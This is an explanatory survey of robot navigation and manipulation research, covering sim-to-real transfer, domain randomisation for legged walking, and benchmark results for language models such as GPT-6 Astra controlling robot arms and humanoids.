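
A success rate ignores detours, so researchers also report success weighted by path length, or SPL. A failed trial scores 0 and a successful one scores L / max(P, L), where L is the length of the shortest path and P the length of the robot's path. In one of Gervet and colleagues' trials, two systems found the same couch. One took 84 steps and scored 0.74, while the other went through the kitchen, took 181 steps and scored 0.33.

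### Three systems in six homes

By 2022, researchers had tested learned navigation mostly in simulators. Gervet and colleagues put three object-finding systems on a small wheeled robot and ran each 60 times in six homes new to all three.

| System | How it chooses where to go | Simulated homes (%) | Real homes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area | 78 | 80 |
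| Modular | Builds the same map, and a learned policy picks where to search | 81 | 90 |
| End-to-end | One network turns camera images directly into movements | 77 | 23 |

In the modular system, a recognition network labels the parts of each camera image as chair, bed and so on. Software uses depth readings to place these labels on an overhead map of the home, divided into squares 5 cm wide. A policy trained in simulation uses the map and the target's name to choose where to search, and a conventional planner works out the path. Once a square is labeled as the target, the robot goes there.

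The end-to-end network failed in real homes mainly because it had learned from simulated images, which don't look much like real ones. Gervet and colleagues measured this gap by testing recognition networks alone. The accuracy of a network trained on simulated images fell from 0.45 to 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they gave it real ones. The same gap affects an end-to-end policy at every step, and its errors add up over a long search. The gap doesn't appear in a map, where a couch is a patch of squares labelled "couch" in both the simulator and the home. In the system that used a map, only the recognition network processed real images, and it had learned from real photographs.

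The much-quoted fall in success rate from 77 per cent in simulation to 23 per cent in real homes combines results from two versions of the end-to-end network. Gervet and colleagues first tested four versions in one real home, where the version that had scored 77 per cent in simulation failed all ten trials. The version they took to the six homes had scored only 48 per cent in simulation but did best in the first test, with three successes in ten. The fall for that version was therefore from 48 to 23 per cent, which is still large. The change in ranking is more worrying for anyone who relies on simulators, since the best version in simulation was among the worst in the real home.

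Even the modular system, which transferred well, failed for different reasons in simulation and in real homes. In the homes, five of its six failures came from the depth sensor, which can give false readings on mirrors and television screens. The simulator provided perfect depth readings. More than half of the simulated failures came from recognition errors, often on badly reconstructed objects, but recognition errors caused no failures in the homes. A developer who used the simulator to look for weaknesses would have worked on recognition when the main problem in the homes was depth sensing.

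Dividing the system into parts clearly helped, but the single network it was compared with had been trained on unrealistic images and did badly with real ones, so the comparison doesn't show that a single network can't do the job. The table is also weak evidence that the learned choice of where to search helped, since chance could explain the difference between 54 successes and 48.

### Wider training data

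Developers have since tried to narrow the gap between simulated and real images. Qwen-RobotNav, from Alibaba's Qwen team, is a single network that takes colour images, without depth readings, and outputs eight points for the robot to drive through. The *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 15.6 million samples. The team used an image-editing model to make simulated scenes look like photographs, varied the camera's field of view and its height (between 0.5 and 1.5 metres), and had a language model reword the directions. About 15 per cent of the samples were pictures and text that taught the network to recognise and reason about what it is shown, which helps to stop it from forgetting what it knew before robot training.

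On R2R, the larger version of Qwen-RobotNav has a success rate of 66 per cent with one camera and 72 per cent with views in all directions. NaVid, a leading single-camera model from 2024, reached 42 per cent. Qwen-RobotNav is also better at finding objects than older systems that use depth readings, with a success rate of up to 52 per cent in one set of scanned buildings. However, it takes long routes to find them, so its SPL there is only about 0.16.

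The smaller version did only slightly worse with new object names. It found objects from familiar categories in 58 per cent of trials and objects from the test's unseen categories in 53 per cent. π0.5's performance dropped much more on unfamiliar categories in the MESA manipulation tests. However, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues let another model name any object in view when they made the training data, so that data may have included some of the "unseen" categories.

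Vague directions are harder to follow than detailed ones. *See What I Need, Dream What I Want* (2026) introduces a newer model that succeeds 84 per cent of the time on VLNVerse, another simulated test, when the directions describe each step, but only 59 per cent of the time when they give just the general idea.

General-purpose models have improved even faster. *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra with one simulated camera and a few basic movements, and no further training. It succeeded in 81 per cent of trials on 100 R2R routes, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-5.6 in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), which used a similarly simple set-up. Astra's score is not strictly comparable with Qwen-RobotNav's 72 per cent, which covers the full set of unfamiliar buildings. Dai and colleagues also do not know how much navigation data OpenAI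 used in training, so the model may already have trained on these routes or similar ones.

The model attempted every route six times, three at each of two levels of reasoning effort. It always succeeded on 62 routes, always failed on 8 and had mixed results on the other 30. One route required it to stop in a living area with a fireplace and two white sofas. In one run, it found a fireplace and some pale seating and reported that it had arrived, but it was 14.5 metres from the goal. It got the route right in the other two runs at the same level of effort, so a single demonstration could have made it look either competent or confused.

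Researchers have also returned to dividing systems into parts, now within learned models. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, DualVLN, in *Ground Slow, Move Fast*. One part uses the image and the directions to work out where to go, and another produces the movement. The researchers train both parts to work together, whereas Gervet and colleagues' modular system passed information through a hand-designed map.

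### Giving the model a body

In the usual R2R simulator, the robot is little more than a camera gliding through the building, so it can't trip and its view doesn't shake. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, moved several route-following models into a simulator with physical robots, including a humanoid that walks using a learned controller. Success fell by 34 per cent in relative terms. Even NaVid, the best of the transferred models, succeeded only 22 per cent of the time in unfamiliar buildings, and the humanoid fell in about 9 per cent of its trials.

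The simulator let them change the lighting, the robot and the way it moved separately:

| What changed | Navigation model | Success before (%) | Success after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime lighting to dim lighting | NaVid, colour images only | 22.4 | 10.0 |
| Daytime lighting to dim lighting | RDP, colour and depth | 22.0 | 22.3 |
| Humanoid to a low four-legged robot | CMA | 16.0 | 4.7 |
| Same change, after training on several robots | CMA | 26.9 | 23.8 |
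| Gliding to walking | CMA | 21.3 | 13.5 |

Wang and colleagues blame most of the loss on the four-legged robot's low camera, which is only about half a metre from the floor. Training on data from a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot, as well as from the original simulator, removed most of the loss. Training on images recorded while the robot walked raised success with a walking robot from 13.5 to 18.8 per cent. Depth readings protected RDP from dim light, much as the map protected Gervet and colleagues' modular system from unrealistic images.

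NaVid did even worse in a laboratory that the researchers had reconstructed from a scan, where it turned in circles and succeeded less than 6 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that the cause was image noise too faint for a person to notice. If they are right, this is a clear case of brittleness. RDP, a much smaller network, succeeded 31 per cent of the time after training on routes in that laboratory.

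Newer models do better on physical robots but are still far from reliable. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) reports tests in meeting rooms, laboratories, halls and outdoors, in which the robot had to stop within 1.5 metres of its target. A trial counted as a failure if a collision risk forced the testers to take over, and they allowed no retries. The paper's new system succeeded in 60 per cent of trials and DualVLN in 53 per cent. Neither had been trained on data from the physical robot. Gervet and colleagues used a different task, so comparing their results with these gives only a rough measure of progress.

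Other physical tests are harder to interpret. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues show Qwen-RobotNav guiding a four-legged robot 22 metres through an unfamiliar exhibition hall, but give no success rate for such trips. *Embodied Navigation Foundation Model* (2025) uses 110 repeatable test cases, but all take place in a space measuring 5 metres by 5 metres.

Image-goal models have a more basic problem with obstacles. In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five of them on physical robots. The simplest task was to drive less than 4 metres down a corridor to a cardboard box. Two models succeeded in all three attempts, two hit something every time, and the fifth hit something twice. Each model also ran ten trials on a 28-metre loop around an office, and between one and nine of them ended in a collision, depending on the model.

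The researchers then switched to Spot, a four-legged robot whose built-in controller prevents collisions, so the models only had to choose where to go. When the goal was behind the third of several similar doors, the NoMaD model signalled that it had reached the goal in all five trials, but it ended an average of 8 metres away. Snow caused less trouble than might be expected. GNM, the simplest model, ended about a metre from the goal on a 19-metre route across a snowy car park. The ranking of the models is uncertain because each had only three to ten trials in each place, but the repeated collisions in a plain corridor are hard to attribute to chance.

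### How simulated terrain trains a walking policy

Spot's legs were not the main source of failure in those trials. Learned walking policies for other robots also transfer well from simulation. Most rely on *domain randomisation*, which means training a policy in many randomly varied versions of the simulation.

Engineers start with a simulated copy of the robot and some terrain. They then pick ranges for whatever they can't model exactly. In *Beyond Egocentric Limits* (2025), a simulation study of a small four-legged robot, the ranges are:

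| Condition | Range |
|---|---|
| Friction coefficient of the ground | 0.6 to 2.0 |
| Extra mass on the body | 0 to 3 kg |
| Shift in the body's centre of mass | Up to 20 cm either way |
| Motor strength | 80 to 120 per cent of normal |
| Sudden changes in speed, to imitate pushes | Up to 0.5 metres per second |

The simulator draws a value from each range, and the policy controls a simulated robot's attempt to walk, choosing new joint movements 50 times a second. Reinforcement learning rewards progress and stability, then adjusts the policy's network. This repeats with new values, on ramps, gaps and steps of increasing difficulty. After a very large number of attempts, engineers can copy the network to a physical robot.

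Ordinary training in a simulator looks for the policy π that earns the most reward under one set of conditions. Domain randomisation looks for the policy with the highest average,

E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from the chosen ranges,

where ξ is one complete set of conditions, R is the total reward the policy earns under them, and E means the average over all the draws. A gait that works only on high-friction ground scores badly, because many of the draws are slippery. The engineers don't need to know the friction of a particular pavement. They only need the physical robot and the pavement to behave roughly like one of the draws.

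The method also avoids the main weakness of copying, because the policy stumbles constantly in training and earns reward by recovering. For *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), researchers pushed a simulated four-legged robot called ANYmal and occasionally made its feet slippery. The simulated robot in *Learning Agile Locomotion on Risky Terrains* (2023) recovers after missing a stepping stone. The training behind *UEREBot* (2026) also disrupts the robot's sensing, adding errors of up to 3 cm to its position estimate and varying the delay between sensing and moving.

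ANYmal robots with policies trained in simulation have walked over snow, mud and rubble outdoors, although nobody can simulate a particular pile of rubble exactly. Many animals cope with a missing or broken leg, but the ranges above don't include such damage, so they give no reason to expect that the policy would cope with it. Engineers would have to add it to the training.

### Where walking policies fall over

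Randomising some conditions in simulation doesn't protect a policy from an error that is present in every simulation run. The ANYmal researchers first built simulated stairs from a grid of heights, which left the front of each step slightly sloped. The policy learned to exploit the slope and then did poorly on real stairs. The researchers fixed this by building the simulated stairs out of boxes.

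The ranges also have to cover whatever matters for the movement. *Barkour* (2023), a study of robot agility, found that a standard set of ranges worked well at speeds below about 1 metre per second. For faster running, the researchers also had to vary the robot's weight distribution, motor behaviour, and joint friction. Wang and colleagues removed every route with stairs from their tests because their learned walking controller couldn't handle stairs reliably.

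The clearest recent failure comes from *HumanoidVLN* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026), which tested four route-following models on four simulated humanoids, each with its own learned walking policy. Three of the robots fell in 3 to 10 per cent of trials. The fourth, the 1.8-metre Unitree H1, fell in 71 per cent of trials when the NaVILA model steered it and in 27 per cent when DualVLN did. When NaVILA steered one of the other robots, that robot fell in less than 3 per cent of trials.

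Pham and colleagues can't say how much of this comes from the H1's body, its walking policy or the settings that connect the policy to the navigation model. But the falls depended heavily on which model gave the commands, so a walking policy that stays upright under one pattern of starts and turns may fall under another. A low fall rate also doesn't mean the robot reaches its destination. DualVLN succeeded in only 18 to 35 per cent of trials across the four robots, compared with 64 per cent on R2R, although the buildings and directions also differed.

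These falls were simulated, but a small check suggests that the simulator is fairly realistic, at least in predicting where a robot ends up. Pham and colleagues ran DualVLN on 20 routes, both in simulation and on a physical Unitree G1, a smaller humanoid. The robot's final distance from the goal differed by an average of 0.68 metres between simulation and reality. The check covered only two rooms and did not include the robot that kept falling.

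### Why handling objects is harder to randomise

A walking policy depends on a fairly short list of physical conditions, and engineers can vary each one over a range in simulation. They can also generate slopes and steps by formula. The goal hardly changes with the terrain, since the robot always has to stay upright and move in the commanded direction. Many walking policies rely mostly on joint readings and the shape of the ground, so they avoid much of the gap between simulated and real images. The robot can often recover from a badly placed foot with its next step.

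Handling objects offers few of these advantages. A robot that tidies a kitchen has to deal with the shape, weight, stiffness and surface of every object, including towels that fold and food that sticks, and with how the objects press against each other. Each task also needs its own definition of success. The policy usually has to find the objects in camera images, so the engineers also have to randomise the kitchen's appearance.

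Domain randomisation has worked for some manipulation, so the difference is one of scope. Gervet and colleagues give the example of robot hands that turn a single object, where engineers need to vary only the physics and that object's appearance. They considered doing the same for images of entire houses an open problem. Qwen-RobotNav partly addresses this problem for navigation with edited images and varied cameras, but its developers did not need to simulate a robot handling objects, such as picking up a wet plate.

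A policy that keeps a robot upright on rubble can't find a bed or follow directions to the bathroom. Its robustness comes from practising one skill under a very wide range of conditions, so a robot can be robust without being generally intelligent. The same evidence weakens the inference from brittleness to a lack of general intelligence, because a policy that fails when the camera moves may have had too little practice with moving cameras. But engineers can list most of what makes walking difficult before training, and nobody has managed to do that for housework, so more practice might not fix every failure.

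## General-purpose language models as robot controllers

Most of the policies described so far learned from demonstrations or from practice in a simulator, and gaps in that training explain much of their brittleness. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and researchers soon used it to control robot arms without further training. A model used this way needs no demonstrations of a task, so narrow demonstrations can't limit it. In early tests Astra got the top score on a public robotics benchmark, but some equipment was damaged.

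### A target for the hand

Language models have helped to control robots since before ChatGPT. In April 2022, a Google system called SayCan used one to break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, and other software turned each step into movement (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In the newer approach, the language model also controls the movements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this *LLM as policy* (LLM stands for large language model) in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*. The term applies only when no other trained program sits between the model and the robot, and the model has had no further training for the robot or the task.

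A *harness* is the software, tools and instructions that connect a language model to a robot. In Zhang and colleagues' harness, the model controls a simulated robot with two arms. At each turn, it receives images from cameras on the robot's head and both wrists, the position of each gripper, the joint angles and a text record of the trial so far. It outputs a target for one or both hands, which can include a point in space, an angle and how far to open the gripper. The harness then uses ordinary geometry, known as *inverse kinematics*, to calculate the joint angles that would put the hand there. The arm moves, and the model receives new images and how far the hand ended up from the target.

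To pick up a cup, the model might choose a point just above it, use the next wrist-camera image to correct the position by 2 cm, then lower the hand and close the gripper. Zhang and colleagues did not give the model a "pick up" command, because that would have solved part of the task for it. They also gave it no depth readings, so it had to estimate distances from the images.

### 2,100 trials on RoboDojo

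RoboDojo is a benchmark with 42 simulated tabletop tasks, and in September 2026 its public leaderboard listed 40 trained policies. Zhang and colleagues, some of whom work on RoboDojo, ran Astra 50 times on each task. It fully succeeded in 472 of the 2,100 trials, or 22.48 per cent. The success rate was 19.34 per cent for the best trained policy, DM0.5, and 6.91 per cent for π0.5.

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.5 used the same harness and succeeded in only 0.88 per cent of trials. DeepSeek-Flash, which had ten trials per task, reached 1.92 per cent. The harness alone therefore can't explain Astra's result, and in September that result applied to one model and couldn't be generalized to other language models.

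RoboDojo sorts its tasks into five groups, and the overall figure is the average of the five.

| Group | GPT-6 Astra (%) | DM0.5 (%) | Best trained policy in the group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | 30.5 | 11.0 | 17.0 |
| Precision | 4.0 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Long tasks | 8.3 | 19.5 | 32.3 |
| Memory | 38.7 | 47.4 | 47.4 |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |

Without the last group, Astra would lose its lead, averaging 20.4 per cent to DM0.5's 23.7 per cent. By 1 October, Williams wrote that Astra had "briefly" been the top-rated model on the benchmark.

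The comparison was not quite even. Zhang and colleagues gave the language models a short text from RoboDojo's wiki that described each task and how the benchmark scores it. For the general pickup task, it specified that the robot had to lift the object at least 10 cm. The trained policies' scores came from the leaderboard, and nobody reran them with the extra text. The text can't have been enough to produce Astra's narrow lead on its own, since GPT-5.5 received it too, but it may account for some of that lead. The trained policies had a different advantage because they had learned from robot data, while Astra had no training for the benchmark.

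### Choosing the right tile and failing to place it

One RoboDojo task requires the robot to pick out the tile that matches an opponent's play. Astra failed this task in all 50 trials, although Zhang and colleagues describe a trial in which it chose the correct tile. The best trained policy succeeded 90 per cent of the time. On a tower-building task, Astra succeeded in 2 per cent of trials and the best trained policy in 79 per cent. In one failure, the arm knocked over the existing tower on its way to the next block.

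The pattern reverses when the hard part is deciding what to do. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60 per cent of trials and completed an equation in 40 per cent, while no trained policy exceeded 5 per cent on either task. Its success at folding clothes fits this division less neatly. Astra earned 76 points out of 100 in partial credit on that task, more than any of the four leading trained policies. Cloth usually stays where the robot leaves it, so a slow controller has time to correct a bad fold.

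Zhou and colleagues found much the same split when they tested Astra on 164 tasks from five benchmarks. Astra succeeded in 73 per cent of trials on tasks that depend on understanding an instruction, 36 per cent on tasks that need precision and 33 per cent on long sequences. The groups overlap and the benchmarks differ in difficulty, so these figures don't isolate separate abilities. They therefore also created LIBERO-GeoMotion, a set of tasks that are easy to understand but require the robot to move and turn an object in a carefully controlled way. Astra succeeded in 11 per cent of those trials. It also made planning mistakes. In a LIBERO-Plus task, it opened a drawer that then blocked its way to the bowl it had to put inside.

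Part of the problem is what the model can sense. In three examples, Zhou and colleagues found that Astra's distance estimates were off by an average of 1.9, 3.4 and 3.8 cm. A gripper may have only a centimetre to spare on each side of a cup, so with errors of that size it would often knock the cup over. On four difficult tasks, the model succeeded in 47.5 per cent of trials with images alone, 60 per cent when the researchers added the cameras' positions and lens settings, and 67.5 per cent when they added an exact depth map instead.

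Touch made a larger difference. On five tasks such as inserting an HDMI plug, Astra succeeded 14 per cent of the time with cameras alone. Adding images from touch sensors on the gripper raised this to 30 per cent, and providing the same forces as numbers raised it to 50 per cent. So Astra's poor precision on RoboDojo, which provides neither depth nor touch, partly reflects missing information. But half the trials still failed even with the numerical force readings, so better sensors would not solve the whole problem.

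Performance also depended on the type of hand. On 24 tasks for a humanoid with jointed fingers, Astra's success rate was 19 per cent. OpenWAM-α, a world action model trained on robot data, reached 60.5 per cent.

### When a demonstration makes things worse

A trained policy usually needs dozens of demonstrations of a task. A language model can take a demonstration as part of its instructions, without any change to its network, so a single example might help. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 340 scenes from 34 tasks. Each example showed the same task with the objects arranged differently.

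Astra did worse when it was given an example. It succeeded in 22.9 per cent of the scenes without one, 17.9 per cent with an example made up of images and hand positions, and 12.9 per cent with a description in words. With the image examples, it failed in 48 scenes where it had succeeded without them, and succeeded in 31 where it had failed. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 7 per cent of the time, so this drop could be luck. With the written examples, it failed in 52 scenes where it had previously succeeded and succeeded in 18 where it had failed, which is very unlikely to be luck.

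Zhou and colleagues found that detailed demonstrations helped Astra on five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus. It succeeded in 64 per cent of trials with no demonstration, 78 per cent with a written description of the steps, and 86 per cent when it also had video frames and the recorded movements. Showing it only the first and last frames lowered success to 46 per cent.

The two studies' results probably differ because the demonstrations matched the test more closely in LIBERO-Plus than in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Many LIBERO-Plus variants change the lighting, background or camera but leave the objects where they were, so the recorded movement is still nearly right. In Zhang and colleagues' scenes the objects had moved, so a model that copied positions from the example would reach for the wrong place. Zhang and colleagues suggest this explanation, but their experiment doesn't test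 it. If it is correct, Astra can make a milder version of the mistake that trained policies make when a bottle has moved and they reach for its old position.

### Upside-down cameras and reversed directions

Changes in camera position are among the most damaging for trained policies, so Zhang and colleagues tried much stranger changes on Astra. They chose eight scenes in which Astra had already picked up the right object, then altered its inputs or the effect of its commands. Astra succeeded in all eight scenes when the researchers turned every image upside down, in six when they mirrored the images, and in three when they shifted every movement by a random distance averaging 10 cm.

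The researchers also reversed all three axes of the coordinate system, so moving forward required a command with the opposite sign. Astra succeeded in four of the eight scenes. In one of them, after seeing the edge of the table in the wrist image, it wrote that it had forward and back reversed, and it changed its later commands. The permitted ranges in its instructions had also changed sign, which may have given it a hint.

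Eight trials per condition is very few, and the researchers did not test any trained policy under the same changes. LIBERO-Plus allows a fairer comparison. Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 83.5 per cent on it for Astra and cite an official figure of 83.9 per cent for π0.5. Astra had not been trained on the benchmark, though it received a demonstration for each task. So on one standard test of brittleness, a general-purpose model was already about as robust as π0.5, one of the best publicly downloadable robot policies.

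### One model, several scores

Zhou and colleagues also ran Astra on RoboDojo and got 26.92 per cent, about four percentage points more than Zhang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues ran only ten trials per task, so chance could explain much of the gap. Their harness also gave the model more help than Zhang and colleagues' did. It provided demonstrations and the camera settings, let the model retrieve old images, used a higher reasoning setting, and included a tool for checking whether the task was complete.

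A harness can make a large difference on memory tasks. To save space, Zhang and colleagues kept images only from the last two turns, and Astra succeeded on 38.7 per cent of RoboDojo's memory tasks. Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, kept a sample of images from the whole trial. They used a different benchmark, RoboMME, in which the robot has to, for example, count its own movements or remember which container hides a cube. Astra succeeded in 92.1 per cent of 800 trials, compared with 60.8 per cent for the best trained policy on the leaderboard. People scored 90.5 per cent, but they picked from a menu of skills that the simulator carried out, so their score isn't directly comparable.

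Jedlicki and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment with that menu of skills. Giving Astra more frequent images on some tasks and correcting a prompt raised its success rate from 77.8 to 92.3 per cent. The same changes raised the success rate of GPT-4o, a much older OpenAI model, only from 30.8 to 31.9 per cent. A strong model can therefore perform well below its ability because of a poor harness, but improving the harness does little for a weak model.

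Rules about when a trial ends also affect the score. Of Astra's 63 failures on RoboMME, 23 came from one task in which the robot pushes a cube to a target. The benchmark counts a push as complete only if the gripper is open at the end, and in all 23 failures Astra declared the task finished with the gripper still closed. RoboDojo limits how far the arms can move in a trial, and Zhang and colleagues capped each trial at 100 calls to the model. In one trial with only one wrist camera working, the robot was looking for a corkscrew and used 15 calls on a toy quadcopter, a wrench and a tape measure. It reached the movement limit before it could finish. When the researchers raised both limits, it succeeded in 38 calls.

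### On physical robots

Zhang and colleagues planned to run RoboDojo's official tests on physical robots but had to stop because Astra repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some of these damaged equipment, but nobody was hurt. The researchers recorded 33 trials on 12 tasks, and only one trial, which involved stacking bowls, was a complete success. Because safety problems interrupted the testing, these trials can't give a meaningful success rate. The researchers had the impression that Astra understood the tasks more reliably than it carried them out. In separate trials of putting a cup on a shelf with a different arm, they noted both a placement and a drop in mid-air.

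Zhou and colleagues report an overall success rate of 40 per cent in physical trials. Astra was reliable at simple picking and placing, but it failed every attempt at some tasks with tighter constraints. It also chose unsafe ways to grip objects.

Early demonstrations were more encouraging. A group called Robocurve published tests in which Astra picked up and placed blocks, which Zhang and colleagues describe as strong results on a small set of custom tasks. In OpenAI's own demonstration, Thijs Simonian of its robotics team connected the model to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture. Williams calls the painting astonishingly good after five attempts. Painting doesn't require much precision, though, because a brush that lands a centimetre off target still leaves paint on the canvas.

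The most informative physical test so far is Ember-0, from the robot infrastructure company XDOF. A two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times, and human reviewers record completed steps, missed grasps and collisions. QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 per cent of trials and that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 41.2 per cent about two months later. With 480 trials per model, chance can't plausibly explain a gain that large.

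The largest improvement was in picking up bread with tongs, which rose from 10 to 90 per cent and accounts for 5 of the 21.6 points gained. GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt. No model had done either before, and earlier models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the shirt. XDOF expects models to reach the top of the scale soon.

These gains weaken any claim that language models will always lack the dexterity to handle soft objects or use tools. However, Ember-0 can't show how robust the new model is, because running 30 trials of a task at the same workstations doesn't test the model in different kitchens.

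*HomeBody* (Gu et al., 2026) tested Astra on a Unitree G1 humanoid in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot first explored the room, and Astra used its recordings to build a simulated copy as a kind of map. In one demonstration, someone asked for medicine that was out of sight. The robot fetched it from a drawer it had photographed earlier, then threw away a spoiled carton. Astra chose from ready-made skills such as walking, grasping and opening a drawer, so this isn't LLM as policy in the strict sense. The results are two filmed tasks without a success rate, so they show that a language model can organise a long job in a new room but not how often the job succeeds.

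After an October preview with physical arms, the testing company Artificial Analysis gave several language models control of a simulated G1 humanoid robot. Its report, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), describes ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practiced each task five times and could carry only its notes and code into the test. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 trials, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

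GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a toy piano or using an abacus. In the navigation task, every model crossed the room every time. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Trained policies also tend to do better at navigation than at handling objects.

### Seconds per decision

π0.5 takes about a tenth of a second on one graphics card to compute 2.7 seconds of movement, according to measurements by Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Glimpse of Training VLMs as Foundation Models for Robotic Manipulation*. Astra took an average of 18.3 seconds for each decision on RoboMME. On Ember-0, QbitAI gives an average of 15 seconds for GPT-6 Astra and 10.1 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If a cup starts to slip while the model is computing, it will have hit the floor long before the next command.

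Simulation tests mostly hide this problem because the simulated world stops while the model computes. Guo and colleagues kept the simulator running while their own, much faster model computed, and enforced the benchmark's time limit. The model's success rate was 11 to 13 per cent, compared with 18 per cent when the simulator paused. Astra's simulated scores therefore probably overstate how well it would do in physical settings where things move by themselves.

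Astra is also slow at whole tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, it took an average of 28 minutes per RoboDojo trial, more than ten times as long as starVLA, a family of trained policies. Cost is less of an obstacle than time. Jedlicki and colleagues paid 309 dollars for 800 trials, about 39 cents each, with an average of 9.5 decisions per trial. Williams adds that Astra needs an internet connection because it is far too large to run on board a robot.

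The model can avoid the delay by writing a program in advance. Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to write one that played a simulated piano with two robot hands, sending new joint positions 20 times a second. After 32 practice attempts, it played a two-handed version of "Twinkle, Twinkle" with a score of 0.90, where 1 means it hit every right note and no wrong ones. A policy trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.89 on the same piece.

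But the program itself was brittle. When the researchers moved the tune up by two semitones, the score fell to 0.68. The program scored 0.90 on a C major scale and 0.56 on a D major scale. The two black keys in D major may explain the lower score, but the test can't rule out other causes. So a general-purpose model can produce a controller that fails outside the conditions it was tuned for, much like a network trained on narrow data.

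A language model can also supervise a fast trained policy, such as a vision-language-action model (VLA). In July 2026 Anthropic found that its newer models were better than older ones at recognising when a VLA's next action would fail. The combined system still did worse than the VLA alone, though the best supervisors came close. The strongest models already helped on tasks the VLA couldn't do by itself.

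### General training or robot data?

Direct control by language models improved quickly. According to Zhang and colleagues, the leading models in the same July study completed at most 5.5 per cent of a set of 40 LIBERO tasks. Two months later, Astra outperformed every trained policy on RoboDojo. Either its general training transferred to robots, or OpenAI trained it on robot data, or both.

OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra acquired its robot skills. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The strengths it lists at the start are computer use, browsing, software, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but not robotics. Guo and colleagues, who tried to reproduce Astra's robot skills, write that it is unclear how to do so because of the limited disclosure about its training. Simonian's painting demonstration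 shows that OpenAI has a robotics team, but not that the model was trained on the team's recordings.

A large but not extraordinary improvement in judging positions could produce the 25-fold rise in success. Suppose a task takes ten steps and a single bad step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 62 per cent of the time will finish about 0.9 per cent of its tasks, which is GPT-5.5's result. Raising that step rate to 86 per cent lifts completion to about 22 per cent, which is Astra's result. These step rates are only illustrative, because real tasks vary in length and allow some recovery.

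Astra's other skills make such an improvement plausible. OpenAI's launch videos included 3D models that Astra had made of a house and a car's transmission, and Williams links this spatial skill to its success with robots. Computer use may be even more similar to robot control. A model that operates a computer receives an image of the screen, picks a point to click, then checks the result and corrects its mistakes. In LLM as policy, the model goes through the same steps but moves a gripper instead of a cursor.

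Astra succeeded in half of the trials with reversed coordinates, which is also mild evidence for general training. A model that had only memorised which commands usually follow which images should do very badly when every direction changes sign.

This ability isn't unique to OpenAI's models. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on 182 manipulation cases, in some of which the model could call ready-made skills. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 47.8 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Argon in 44.0 and Astra in 41.8. The order of these three means little, because each case had a single trial and the budgets differed between batches. If robot data explain the ability, at least three companies probably added such data at about the same time. That is possible, particularly at Google, which develops its own robot models.

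A model can answer spatial questions well and still fail at most manipulation tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Alibaba's Qwen-Max answered 68.9 per cent of questions about spatial relations correctly, almost the same as Astra's 69.4 per cent, but succeeded in only 9.3 per cent of the manipulation cases.

Making a model larger isn't enough to match Astra either. Guo and colleagues tested Qwen models on RoboTwin 2.0's randomised scenes without training them for robots. When they could reason at length before acting, a model with 9 billion parameters succeeded in 8.2 per cent of trials and one with 397 billion succeeded in 9.0 per cent. The extra reasoning helped every Qwen model in the test, and without it these two succeeded in 4 per cent of trials or less.

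Guo and colleagues trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,310 hours of recordings from robots and hand-held grippers, mixed with ordinary questions about images. They rewrote each recording as a short series of text commands, such as "move x +5.0" or "gripper open", so that the model could learn them as language. The trained model, nanoAstra, succeeded in 17.8 per cent of RoboTwin trials without long reasoning, up from 3.2 per cent before training. π0.5 succeeded in 1.4 per cent without training for the benchmark.

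A developer with far more computing power could presumably do the same on a larger scale, so undisclosed robot data remain a possible explanation for at least part of Astra's ability. NanoAstra is still far behind Astra, though. Zhou and colleagues report that Astra scored 76 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, but it had demonstrations and camera settings that nanoAstra didn't have. NanoAstra also lost some of its general ability, dropping from 58.6 to 53.1 per cent on MMMU, a test covering many academic subjects.

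Zhang and colleagues can't rule out that Astra's training data included material related to the RoboDojo benchmark. RoboDojo dates from July 2026, two months before Astra's release, which left little time to train on its tasks specifically. Older benchmarks such as LIBERO had been public for years, so good results on them are weaker evidence of transfer.

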